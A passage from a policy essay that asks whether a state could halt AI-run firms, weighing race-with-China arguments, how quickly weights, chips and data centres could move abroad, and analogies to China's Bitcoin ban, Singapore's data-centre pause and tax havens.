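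Using this kind of power may also weaken it. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never quite felt what it was like on "the side that actually has to face the kill switch". Gordon reports that the head of the South Korean AI company Upstage called for his country to become as self-reliant as it could. If other countries build their own models and data centres in response, the next American order will affect fewer people abroad.

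### Abiri on the race with China

A government that can close AI-run firms must also be willing to accept the losses, and the other part of the case for a powerful state is that politicians overestimate them. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight, so a state should win the race first and write the rules later. Abiri argues that this belief depends on three assumptions and that all of them are doubtful.

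One assumption behind this case is that a lead in AI will last. On a public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. It also attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri explains that new methods make training cheaper, developers publish many of their models, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. American limits on chip sales have also pushed Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently.

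If leads disappear within months, a safety rule that delays development by a few weeks gives up little lasting advantage. But rapid catching up can also undermine a halt, because foreign firms soon have AI about as good as the halting state's and can take over the business of the firms it closes. Abiri also allows that a short lead could justify sacrificing safety if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits.

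Another assumption is that rules slow development enough to matter. Abiri answers with cases in which regulation worked quickly or even helped. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent by letting firms test new products under supervision in a "sandbox". In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and its regulators held back a chatbot from the technology company Baidu for about six months, so American companies are not racing against unregulated Chinese rivals.

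Some of this evidence is weaker than Abiri suggests. Abiri presents one survey as early data on AI regulation, but it was about digital assets. In it, 57 per cent of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth. Abiri also concedes that bad regulation can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. More importantly for a halt, all these industries kept operating. A drug company that gets approval after ten months can then sell its drug, but an AI-run firm under a halt would have no approval to wait for.

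The last assumption is that the first state to get there will be safer. Abiri thinks racing without safeguards makes every country more vulnerable, including the leader, because it makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, later helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually produces systems that no one fully controls. Those who disagree think the leader's advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and military planning would compound until nobody could catch up.

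This part of Abiri's argument helps the case for a halt most. If a country's own AI-run firms endanger it, closing them protects that country even if no other state follows. The share of the harm that a state's own halt prevents (*r* in the earlier inequality) could be close to 1 for harm that stays within its borders, such as a government's loss of control over its tax base or electricity grid. It could still be close to 0 for the loss of oxygen in Critch's story, because everyone breathes the same air.

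In a 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked for many years in China, and the policy analyst Paul Triolo argued that neither the United States nor China could win an AI arms race and that both would do better to cooperate. A government could agree and still hesitate to stop alone, because it might lose out to a rival that continued, and it can't cooperate unless the rival does too.

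### Alexander on what safety rules cost

Scott Alexander, who wrote about the "ascended economy", estimates the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He considers rules like those in recent Californian and New York bills, which would make the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

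Alexander first estimates the cost of testing. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, have budgets of perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year, and Alexander assumes $25 million to allow for higher salaries at a large company. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth at most. People working at AI companies told Alexander that the main burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1 per cent of training costs. Alexander guesses that the next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1 per cent. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold American lead in computing power to about 9.8 times.

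*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of the steps but not the conclusion. It objects that rules slow an organisation by more than their direct cost. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but it holds the business back by far more than that. How much this matters depends on how close the race is and on whether AI begins to improve itself quickly, in which case a delay of months could be decisive. The objection to the figure of 1 or 2 per cent seems fair, but even at ten times that figure the United States would keep most of its lead in computing power.

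A halt would close an AI-run steelmaker, whereas a rule that added 2 per cent to its costs would leave it making steel. Suppose two countries have AI-run sectors of equal size, each growing by 50 per cent a year. If safety rules slow one sector's growth to 49 per cent, it will be about 3 per cent smaller than the other after five years. If one country instead closes its sector, it will have none by then, while the other's will be more than seven times its original size.

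Alexander's reasoning may even count against a halt by the United States alone. Alexander divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and thinks China hopes to win on applications by using slightly weaker AI in factories, drones and robots. Alexander therefore worries more about rules on the use of AI than about rules on its developers. For example, Alexander expects a Colorado law to discourage small businesses from using AI at all, because it requires organisations that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. AI-run firms are applications, so a halt would affect the part of the race where Alexander thinks China is strongest.

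Alexander also does not claim that the United States could safely stop alone. He grants that much stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that the threat from China would then be a relevant objection. He also notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it.

### Companies that said they might leave

AI companies have encouraged the belief that regulation would let China win the AI race, and Abiri collects examples. In a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that laws passed by individual American states could undermine national security. In the same consultation, Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a similar argument, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen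 Chinese companies.

Legislators have reason to check an argument that serves a company's interests, though it may still be true. Company leaders can also change their minds. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries, but three years later he was calling for a slowdown.

Companies have also said that strict rules or poor conditions could drive them abroad. In the best-known case, Sam Altman warned in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said that the company had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that a shortage of electricity might force American developers to move overseas. It was asking for more power stations and faster permits, and it was still in San Francisco when it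 received the Commerce Department's order the following year.

In Britain, 43 per cent of founders told the industry group Tech Nation that they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, a figure that Abiri also cites. This is weak evidence of how many companies would leave because of AI rules, since considering a move is much easier than making one, and Tech Nation emphasised shortages of capital and skilled staff in its evidence to Parliament.

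These cases suggest that legislators should discount such warnings when a rule is moderate. They don't show that the warnings were bluffs, because a legislature that softens a rule in response to a threat also removes the reason to leave. None of these companies faced closure, either. A company that would accept an expensive rule to keep its offices, staff and customers might well leave if the alternative were shutting down, provided it could take enough of the business with it.

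## How much of an AI-run firm could move abroad

An AI-run firm can escape a halt by relocating only if it can move enough of itself to stay in business. Its legal home is no obstacle, since LoPucki found that most places let a company change it with some paperwork and fees, without moving anything else. The firm's other parts take anywhere from minutes to years to move.

### Software and rented computing

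Suppose the AI system that manages a firm has one trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in one byte. Together they fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can send them abroad in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes, at almost no cost. The firm would also need its records, and 100 terabytes of designs, contracts and customer files would take about 22 hours on the same link. Because the transfer makes a copy, the system would remain abroad even if the state later seized the original servers.

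Many AI-run firms would have no model weights to move abroad, because they pay a developer to run the model. Such a firm can log in from another country unless the developer cuts it off, as Anthropic had to do to Fable 5's customers in June. The firm would then have to switch to another model, perhaps one with published weights, and check that its agents still worked.

The software needs chips to run on, but they can be almost anywhere because distance adds little delay. A signal from Texas takes about 12.5 milliseconds to reach New York and about 50 to reach Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write 1,000 words, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. Chinese developers already rent chips abroad, and a consultancy that needs a few racks could probably do so within days.

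A firm that needs thousands of racks would have more trouble. Foo (2026) reports in *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* that 10.3 per cent of the space in Asia Pacific's shared data centres was vacant in the first half of the year. The rate was far lower in some of the most popular places. *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts it at 4.9 per cent in Singapore and 0.7 per cent in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor.

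Vacant data-centre space comes without servers, so the tenant has to bring the chips. An ordinary data centre supplies about 10 kilowatts per rack, but a rack of current AI chips uses over 100 and needs liquid cooling.

Total data-centre capacity abroad is a tighter limit. Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. In mid-2026, data centres of every kind under construction across Asia-Pacific came to 4.8 gigawatts. If AI-run firms used a large part of America's AI computing and all tried to leave at once, most of them would find no room for years. Firms that earned more per chip than anyone else would outbid some existing tenants, however. The displaced tenants would be ordinary businesses, and their governments might object.

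### Chips, buildings and power

A firm that owns its chips could try to ship them abroad. A rack of 72 chips is a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. The brokerage Bernstein puts its cost at $5.9 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), of which $3.4 million is computing hardware and $2.5 million is the physical infrastructure around it. Bernstein puts the total cost of a gigawatt at about $35 billion, which implies roughly 6,000 racks. They would fill a few hundred shipping containers, a small load for a modern container ship.

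So the owner of an AI data centre could in principle ship well over half of it abroad, measured by value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a slightly higher share, $30 billion of hardware in a total of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The owner would need to find a new site with power quickly, because idle hardware is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. On the model's assumptions, electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, so the site would cost its owner nearly $8 billion a year even with everything switched off. Customs officers could also stop the containers, which is much easier than stopping someone from sending a file abroad.

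The firm has to leave behind its building, cooling equipment and substation, and build them again. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that large American sites had taken, or would take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest sites take less than two years to go from empty land to operation. Huxiu reports that Chinese builders in Johor finish in 8 to 12 months, compared with 24 to 36 months for Western competitors, by assembling much of the equipment in factories. However, these sites are smaller than a gigawatt.

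Getting a power supply often takes longer than constructing the building. Large transformers are in short supply worldwide and take 29 to 48 months to deliver, according to Huxiu. An AI-run firm that broke ground in Johor on the day of a halt might finish its halls within a year and then wait another year and a half to three years for transformers. The wait could be longer if the local grid also needed strengthening. Major grid projects in Malaysia typically take five to ten years, and new data centres must show that they have their own power and water before they connect, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). A firm can shorten the wait by burning gas on site, as OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, did at first.

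Few countries could take in a large AI sector. Epoch AI puts 30 gigawatts at about 5 per cent of American power generation and 2.5 per cent of China's, but 25 per cent of Japan's, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. If the United States imposed the halt, China would be the only other country on that list that could supply the power without great strain, but it is short of good chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

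### Factories and robots

An owner could crate and ship robots in weeks, as with chips, but not furnaces, foundations, mines or pipelines. Rebuilding a steelworks takes years, and the new one needs ore, power, trained maintenance workers and a port or railway. A shop or café can't usefully relocate, because its customers live nearby.

An AI-run steelmaker could take more with it than an ordinary one. Much of an ordinary company's knowledge of how to run its plant is held by people who may not want to emigrate, whereas an AI-run firm's is in the AI's weights and the company's records, which can be sent abroad in a day. A new owner abroad could therefore have the same AI managing another steelworks long before anyone finished building a replacement for the original. Foreign competitors would then take over the firm's business sooner, even though no equipment had moved.

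### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China has already tried to shut down a large computing industry on its territory. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make an enormous number of guesses every second, and they earn new bitcoin when they guess right. In June 2021 the government banned mining, citing financial stability and energy use.

China's share of the world's bitcoin mining had already fallen from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, Rauchs found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021). The data came from four mining pools, groups of miners who share their winnings, and covered about 37 per cent of the network. Chinese miners were also used to moving. Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent during the rainy season of 2020, when hydropower there was cheap, as miners trucked in their machines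 from Xinjiang and other places.

After China's ban, the Bitcoin network's total computing power fell to a low of 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it had recovered to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. These figures are from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which also tracked where the mining took place.

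| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

*As Rauchs and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported.*

Shares of Bitcoin mining can mislead here, because every other country's share rose automatically when China's dropped out. American mining did grow, from 26 exahashes per second in June to 71 in January, though the growth had begun before the ban. Kazakhstan had cheap electricity but not enough of it. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024), in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, cite a 7.4 per cent rise in electricity consumption in the nine months after China's ban, along with repeated power cuts. The Kazakh government then raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered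 ones. Mining there fell by about a tenth between October and January.

The zero for China in August is probably wrong. In September the reported figure jumped to 22.3 per cent of the world total, and the Cambridge centre doubted that anyone could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thought that many miners had more likely never stopped and had used virtual private networks to disguise their location. The exodus was therefore smaller than the map showed. Those who stayed used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

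Bitcoin mining in China later grew again. The tracking service Hashrate Index put the country back in third place at the end of October 2025, with a 14 per cent share, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, which attributes the return to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces. Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025) reports that another firm, CryptoQuant, estimated the share at 15 to 20 per cent. Sales of mining machines also suggest a rebound, since the manufacturer Canaan earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024.

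The world total recovered within six months, and after four years the ban had cut China's share by more than half. The total might have grown faster without the ban, so leakage may have been somewhat below 100 per cent, but it was clearly very high.

Bitcoin mining had a special reason to recover after China's miners switched off. Ibañez and colleagues explain that the network pays out the same amount of bitcoin however many machines are running. With China's miners gone, everyone else's expected winnings went up, which drew in more machines until mining was no more profitable than before. If the price of bitcoin stays the same, total mining should return to its old level, in places where it is legal.

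AI-run firms compete for demand that is less fixed. When a steelmaker closes, its competitors can similarly take its orders. But AI-run firms that trade largely with one another are also one another's customers, so closing some of them reduces orders for the rest. Leakage should therefore be lower, and lower still if the state ordering the halt held a large part of the network.

A cryptocurrency mining machine is about the size of a shoebox, needs few staff and can run in a container beside a gas well. The coins it produces need no delivery and sell at the same price everywhere. An AI-run firm that trades securities or writes software is fairly similar, and I expect it would move abroad about as easily as a mining firm.

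A steelmaker or a chain of shops could not move abroad as easily as China's cryptocurrency miners did. China also failed to keep the mining machines in the country, or did not try very hard, whereas a state trying to halt AI-run firms could stop AI chips at customs. Large firms would find it harder to hide, too. A few racks might escape notice, as the underground miners did, but Epoch AI points out that the cooling equipment of a gigawatt data centre is visible in satellite images.

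### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore limited data centres more gently. From 2019 to 2022 the government approved no new ones, because they were straining the supply of land, water and electricity. It passed no law, but companies could not get permits, and the government acknowledged the pause only in late 2020, according to a trade feature on BeBeez. In January 2022 the trade minister told parliament that the country had more than 70 data centres with about 1,000 megawatts of capacity and would be more selective about new ones (Gan (2022), in *Written reply to PQ on data centres*).

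Existing sites stayed open, and companies could finish projects they had already started. The property firm JLL lists several data centres that opened in 2021 and 2022, including Google's third. But total capacity barely grew. The market research firm DC Byte (2025) counted 1,072 megawatts in operation at the start of 2025.

Johor, less than a kilometre across the strait at its narrowest point, had about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. Foo reports that it had nearly 400 megawatts in operation by the start of 2025 and 1,110 by mid-2026, with another 602 under construction. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of the pause and puts its gain at $35 billion.

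The pause explains only part of this. Huxiu reports that land in Johor costs between a twentieth and a fiftieth of what it does in Singapore, and electricity about half. Some of the building would therefore have gone there anyway. Most of the capacity also opened after the pause had ended, during the worldwide boom in AI. But Singapore never went back to approving data centres freely. In August 2026 it offered permits for 200 megawatts, far less than companies had applied for. Nobody knows how much companies would have built in Singapore without any limit, so the case does not give a figure for leakage.

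Singapore's pause on new data centres shows how long displacement takes when the activity needs buildings and power. Bitcoin mining recovered from China's ban in six months, but Johor took about seven years from the start of the pause to match Singapore's capacity, even with a welcoming government, cheap land and customers next door.

Singapore's policy did not force any existing data centre to close, so it resembles a halt to the expansion of AI-run firms more than a halt to their operation. In a fast-growing industry, limiting expansion could matter more than closing existing sites. If computing capacity doubled every year, the sites in use on the day of a halt would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, and companies could build the rest elsewhere.

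Johor also shows that a host can become less willing to take data centres. By 2031 its new data centres could use 18 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity, up from 6 per cent in 2026, according to a forecast reported by Xinhua. The increase would take up more than 90 per cent of the extra power generation expected on the peninsula. Residents have protested, and Johor has banned two types of data centre that use a lot of water. An analyst quoted by AsiaOne already sees more enquiries about Thailand, and the capacity under construction in Bangkok more than doubled in the first half of 2026. Each host may accept only a limited number of data centres, but developers have so far found other places to build.

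### Local limits in the United States

American towns and counties have recently tried to keep data centres out. Most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), and New York has a statewide moratorium. Developers can avoid a local ban by building in another county, which is even easier than moving abroad because the same national law applies there.

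These limits seem to have stopped little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at projects one by one and found that more than 300 local moratoriums were likely to delay only three of them. Those three account for 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas, excluding a separate pause in Texas. Most moratoriums did not cover a project's site, permit or timeline.

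Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, gives a larger figure of $130 billion for a single quarter. At Bernstein's cost per gigawatt, that would be about 3.7 gigawatts, so the two figures are closer than they look. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that, besides bans, power shortages and other constraints are delaying even more projects.

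Neither count shows where the delayed projects went. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may move a proposal to a neighbouring district with weaker rules. This is plausible, but the report doesn't measure it. Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection* describes operators redirecting billions of dollars to new markets. Blackridge sells research to the industry, so its claim deserves less weight than a count of actual projects. Because so few of the bans are binding, the American evidence cannot settle how much development a binding ban would displace.

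### What a halting state could still seize

| Part of the firm | Time to have it working abroad | What the state could seize at home |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Days or weeks | The old registration, which the firm can replace |
| Model weights | Minutes or hours | The originals, but no copies already abroad |
| Rented computing | Days for a few racks, years for gigawatts | Chips in domestic data centres |
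| Owned chips | Weeks to ship, longer to find power for them | Nearly all, if customs act in time |
| Data centres | One to four years | All |
| Power supply | Two to ten years where the grid is short | All |
| Factories | Years | All, including robots still on site |

*The times are rough estimates from the figures above.*

Whether the parts in the middle of the table could be moved depends on how much warning owners get. The Commerce Department's order in June took effect within hours, and a similar order would leave no time to move the chips. A bill that spent six months in a legislature would give owners time to ship them and to sign leases abroad before their competitors did. A copy of the weights would probably be abroad in either case, since a careful firm would keep a foreign backup long before anyone proposed a halt.

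If a state closed the local office of an AI-run consultancy, the same system could be serving the same clients from another country a week later. The state could seize a steelmaker's furnaces, its robots and most of its chips. The steelmaker's software might survive abroad, but it would have nothing to run until somebody there bought it or built it a plant. An AI-run sector that depended on gigawatts of computing would be in a similar position for perhaps two to four years, about the time it would take to replace the seized data centres with new ones abroad.

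## What tax havens and offshoring show

Multinational companies have long moved profits to places with lower taxes, and manufacturers have sometimes moved dirty work to places with weaker environmental rules. Economists have studied both for decades and have evidence on how much profit and production moves and how other states respond. Most of these taxes and rules are milder than a halt, since a company can stay and pay the tax or install a pollution filter.

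### Why small states undercut large ones

The standard explanation comes from Kanbur and Keen's *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (1993), which models two countries of different sizes. The model covers taxes on goods that shoppers can buy on either side of a border, but the same reasoning works for firms.

Suppose a large state has 90 firms, a small one has 10, and each firm pays a charge of 20. The small state cuts its charge to 10, and 30 firms move there. It loses 100 on the firms it already had, but the new firms pay 300, so its revenue rises from 200 to 400. The large state's revenue falls from 1,800 to 1,200.

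The large state has no reason to do the same. If it cut its charge to 10 first and attracted all 10 of the small state's firms, it would gain 100 from them and lose 900 from its own firms. Nor would it gain by matching the small state's cut. All its firms would return, but they would pay only 900 in total, less than the 1,200 it collects from the 60 that stayed.

Kanbur and Keen also compared two remedies. The small country loses if both countries adopt a single rate between the two they would choose in competition, but both gain if they agree only on a minimum rate in that range. The example gives the same result if three firms move for every 1 of difference between the charges, which fits the 30 firms above. With a minimum charge of 14, the large state does best by charging 22.

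| Situation | Small state's charge, firms and revenue | Large state's charge, firms and revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20 × 10 = 200 | 20 × 90 = 1,800 |
| Small state undercuts | 10 × 40 = 400 | 20 × 60 = 1,200 |
| Large state matches the cut | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 90 = 900 |
| Both charge 14 | 14 × 10 = 140 | 14 × 90 = 1,260 |
| Minimum charge of 14 | 14 × 34 = 476 | 22 × 66 = 1,452 |

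The small state gains from the floor because the large state raises its own charge in response, and 24 firms still find it worth moving. These results depend on the model's assumptions. In *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, Yasar (2025) let producers' prices differ between the two countries and found that shoppers may then cross from the small country to the large one, and that a single rate can benefit the small country.

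### What a host of AI-run firms would gain

A state that wanted to attract AI-run firms during a halt elsewhere would offer them permission to operate. In return it would get taxes, licence fees, investment and customers for its electricity.

Once the large state has closed its 90 firms, the small state doesn't have to undercut anyone. It could keep its charge at 20, take in the same 30 firms and collect 800, twice what it would earn as a tax haven. If several small states wanted the firms, competition would push the charge back down, but the firms could still relocate.

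A small host would also bear little of any global harm. Suppose the 30 firms do 1,000 worth of damage, spread evenly over the world's population, and the host has 1 per cent of that population. The host gains 600 in revenue and suffers 10 in damage, while other countries suffer the remaining 990. Hosting the firms would leave it far better off, even if its government fully believed in the danger.

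In practice, a small state might not have the electricity or land for 30 large firms, and Johor's residents have already objected to much less. The large state might also intervene. In the tax example it can only set its own rate, and its best option is to tolerate the haven, but a government that had closed 90 firms out of fear would have a much stronger motive to stop 30 of them from reopening next door.

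### How much profit moves to tax havens

Multinationals shifted $616 billion in profits to tax havens in 2015, according to *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022). That was 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their parent companies' home countries.

Companies do not report how much profit they shift to tax havens, so Thomas Tørsløv and colleagues estimated it by comparing profits with wages. Local companies in tax havens typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, while foreign companies' subsidiaries in Ireland made about $8. The estimate assumes that without profit shifting, foreign subsidiaries in a haven would earn as much per dollar of wages as local companies there. Local Irish companies make about 50 cents, so if a foreign subsidiary in Ireland paid $1 billion in wages and booked $8 billion in profit, the method would count $7.5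 billion of that profit as shifted.

Tørsløv and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the gap in profitability could come from legitimate differences in capital, such as foreign subsidiaries having more machinery per worker. They also checked the total against separate records of the unusually large royalties, management fees and interest that flow into havens, and got a similar figure of $649 billion.

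The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of the study treated ordinary tax competition among developed countries much like evasion through rogue ones. This is a fair criticism of the word "haven", which the research applies to Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland as well as Bermuda. The distinction matters less for halting an AI-run economy, because a firm that moved to a respectable country would be just as far beyond the reach of the state trying to halt it.

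The newest estimates, in Gidron, Wier and Zucman's *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, are that companies shifted 4 per cent of foreign profits to havens in 1975 and 34 per cent in 2023. The tax lost rose from about 1 to 8 per cent of all corporate tax. The share of profits shifted grew by 0.7 percentage points a year until 2015 and has since fallen by 0.3 points a year.

American multinationals account for the entire decline in profit shifting between 2018 and 2023. In 2017 the United States had cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent and introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income. One large state, acting mostly on its own companies, therefore seems to have reduced profit shifting without waiting for other states, although an international effort against tax avoidance was also under way. But the United States did this partly by lowering the tax on profits kept at home, and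 a state that halts its AI-run firms cannot offer them a comparable incentive to stay.

### Booked profits, plants and staff

Most of this profit moved on paper. Tørsløv and colleagues describe three ways to move it. Subsidiaries can trade with each other at distorted prices, lend to each other at high interest, or transfer patents, trademarks and algorithms to a haven and then pay to use them. Employees mostly stay where they are. In 2014, only 8 per cent of the research staff at American multinationals' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens. Yet relative to wages, subsidiaries in havens made more than seven times as much profit as those elsewhere.

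The 34 per cent therefore doesn't show that work has moved beyond a government's reach. If a German factory's profits appear in Luxembourg, the factory is still in Germany, and the German government can close it. Shifting profits abroad hinders a tax authority without moving the work that a government would need to halt.

For some AI-run firms, though, moving the business on paper is nearly the same as moving its operations. When an ordinary software company transfers its code to an Irish subsidiary, its programmers stay in California. An AI-run software company would have few programmers to leave behind. The tax evidence probably understates how much of such a company would leave, though it probably overstates how much of a steelmaker would.

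### A minimum tax of 15 per cent

In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals, those with yearly revenue above €750 million. The first countries began to apply it in 2024. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) explains how three rules decide who collects the difference when a company pays less than 15 per cent in some country:

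1. The country where the company made the profit may collect it, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country may, under the "income inclusion rule".
3. If the home country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates may, under the "undertaxed profits rule".

Suppose a subsidiary makes a profit of 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside deductions for staff and equipment, the group owes another 10. If the haven refuses to join the scheme, another government can collect the 10. The haven's low rate then no longer saves the company anything, and the haven loses revenue it could have collected itself.

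Many havens drew the obvious conclusion. By January 2026, Bruegel reports, 46 jurisdictions had a domestic top-up tax, including most of those with low taxes or none. Ireland expects to collect €5 billion from it next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey expect windfalls too. Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax, as Speck (2026) relays in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*

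The OECD (2026), the intergovernmental organisation that oversees the scheme, estimates that the tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 per cent compared with a world without it. It expects the differences between countries' effective tax rates to shrink by 19 to 25 per cent, which would leave most of the gap in place.

The tax has apparently not driven much real business away so far. An OECD paper, *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. Those above it paid higher effective rates in 2024, but the OECD found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this conclusion premature. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* (Michel 2026), he uses other estimates of how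 companies respond to taxes to calculate that investment will eventually fall by about 8 per cent. He also notes that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, about a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023.

Michel's objection to the investment finding seems right, because companies rarely abandon a plant in the first year of a new tax. But even a loss of 8 per cent, his figure, would leave most of the investment in place, and that figure includes investment that companies would cancel as well as any they would move.

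### The exemption for American companies

Governments have applied the scheme much less firmly to the United States, the largest hold-out. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Congress then drafted section 899, which would have put heavy taxes on American income going to countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies. In June the other G7 members agreed to exclude American companies from key parts of the scheme, and the United States dropped section 899 in return, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Global Minimum Tax in Limbo Following Bessent, G7 Agreement*.

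In January 2026, all 147 countries and jurisdictions in the negotiating group accepted this "side-by-side" arrangement. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, groups with an American parent are exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, according to EY (2026). They still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where their subsidiaries make profits. Bessent called the deal "a historic victory in preserving U.S. sovereignty" in *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*, a US Treasury statement.

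The United States has its own minimum tax of 14 per cent, but it applies to a company's average rate across all foreign countries. An American company that makes 100 in a country with no tax and 100 in a country that charges 30 per cent pays an average of 15 per cent and owes nothing more at home. Under the international rules, a company based elsewhere would owe another 15 on its untaxed profits. The American company would owe that 15 only if the no-tax country had a domestic top-up tax.

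Bruegel argues that European Union countries had large enough markets to apply the undertaxed profits rule to American companies anyway, but gave way because they feared retaliation. Michel thinks the exemption did little damage because the American minimum tax already had much of the same effect. He also argues that countries could have achieved most of that effect by each taxing their own multinationals.

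The scheme did not need the consent of small hold-outs, which is encouraging for a halt. Members could tax profits booked in a haven because the companies that booked them had a parent or another subsidiary in a member state. Once a haven had nothing to gain by staying out, it usually joined. States that agreed on a halt might similarly look for something that firms in a host country still needed from them.

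But states that agreed to a halt could not copy the top-up itself, because they can collect tax that a hold-out leaves uncollected but have no similar way to close a factory that it leaves open. Collecting the top-up also brings in money, while enforcing a halt would only cost money, so a government would have to be much more worried to enforce a halt than to collect the top-up.

Exempting a large hold-out would weaken a halt more than it weakens a minimum tax. A minimum tax that misses some American profits still raises revenue from everyone else. Suppose every state joined a halt except one that hosted 40 per cent of the world's AI-run activity, and that no firms moved there. If activity in that state grew by 50 per cent a year, the world total would return to its old level in about 2.3 years. Relocation would shorten that time.

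The United States could make its threat because other countries depended on access to its economy. Any state with a large AI-run economy would probably have similar leverage, and a stronger reason to use it, since a halt would cost it far more than a few percentage points of tax.

### Offshoring under environmental rules

Taxes mostly move profits, so environmental rules are a better guide to whether production moves. A "pollution haven" is a country that attracts dirty industries because its rules are weaker. Economists have looked for such havens since the 1970s and at first found little evidence of them.

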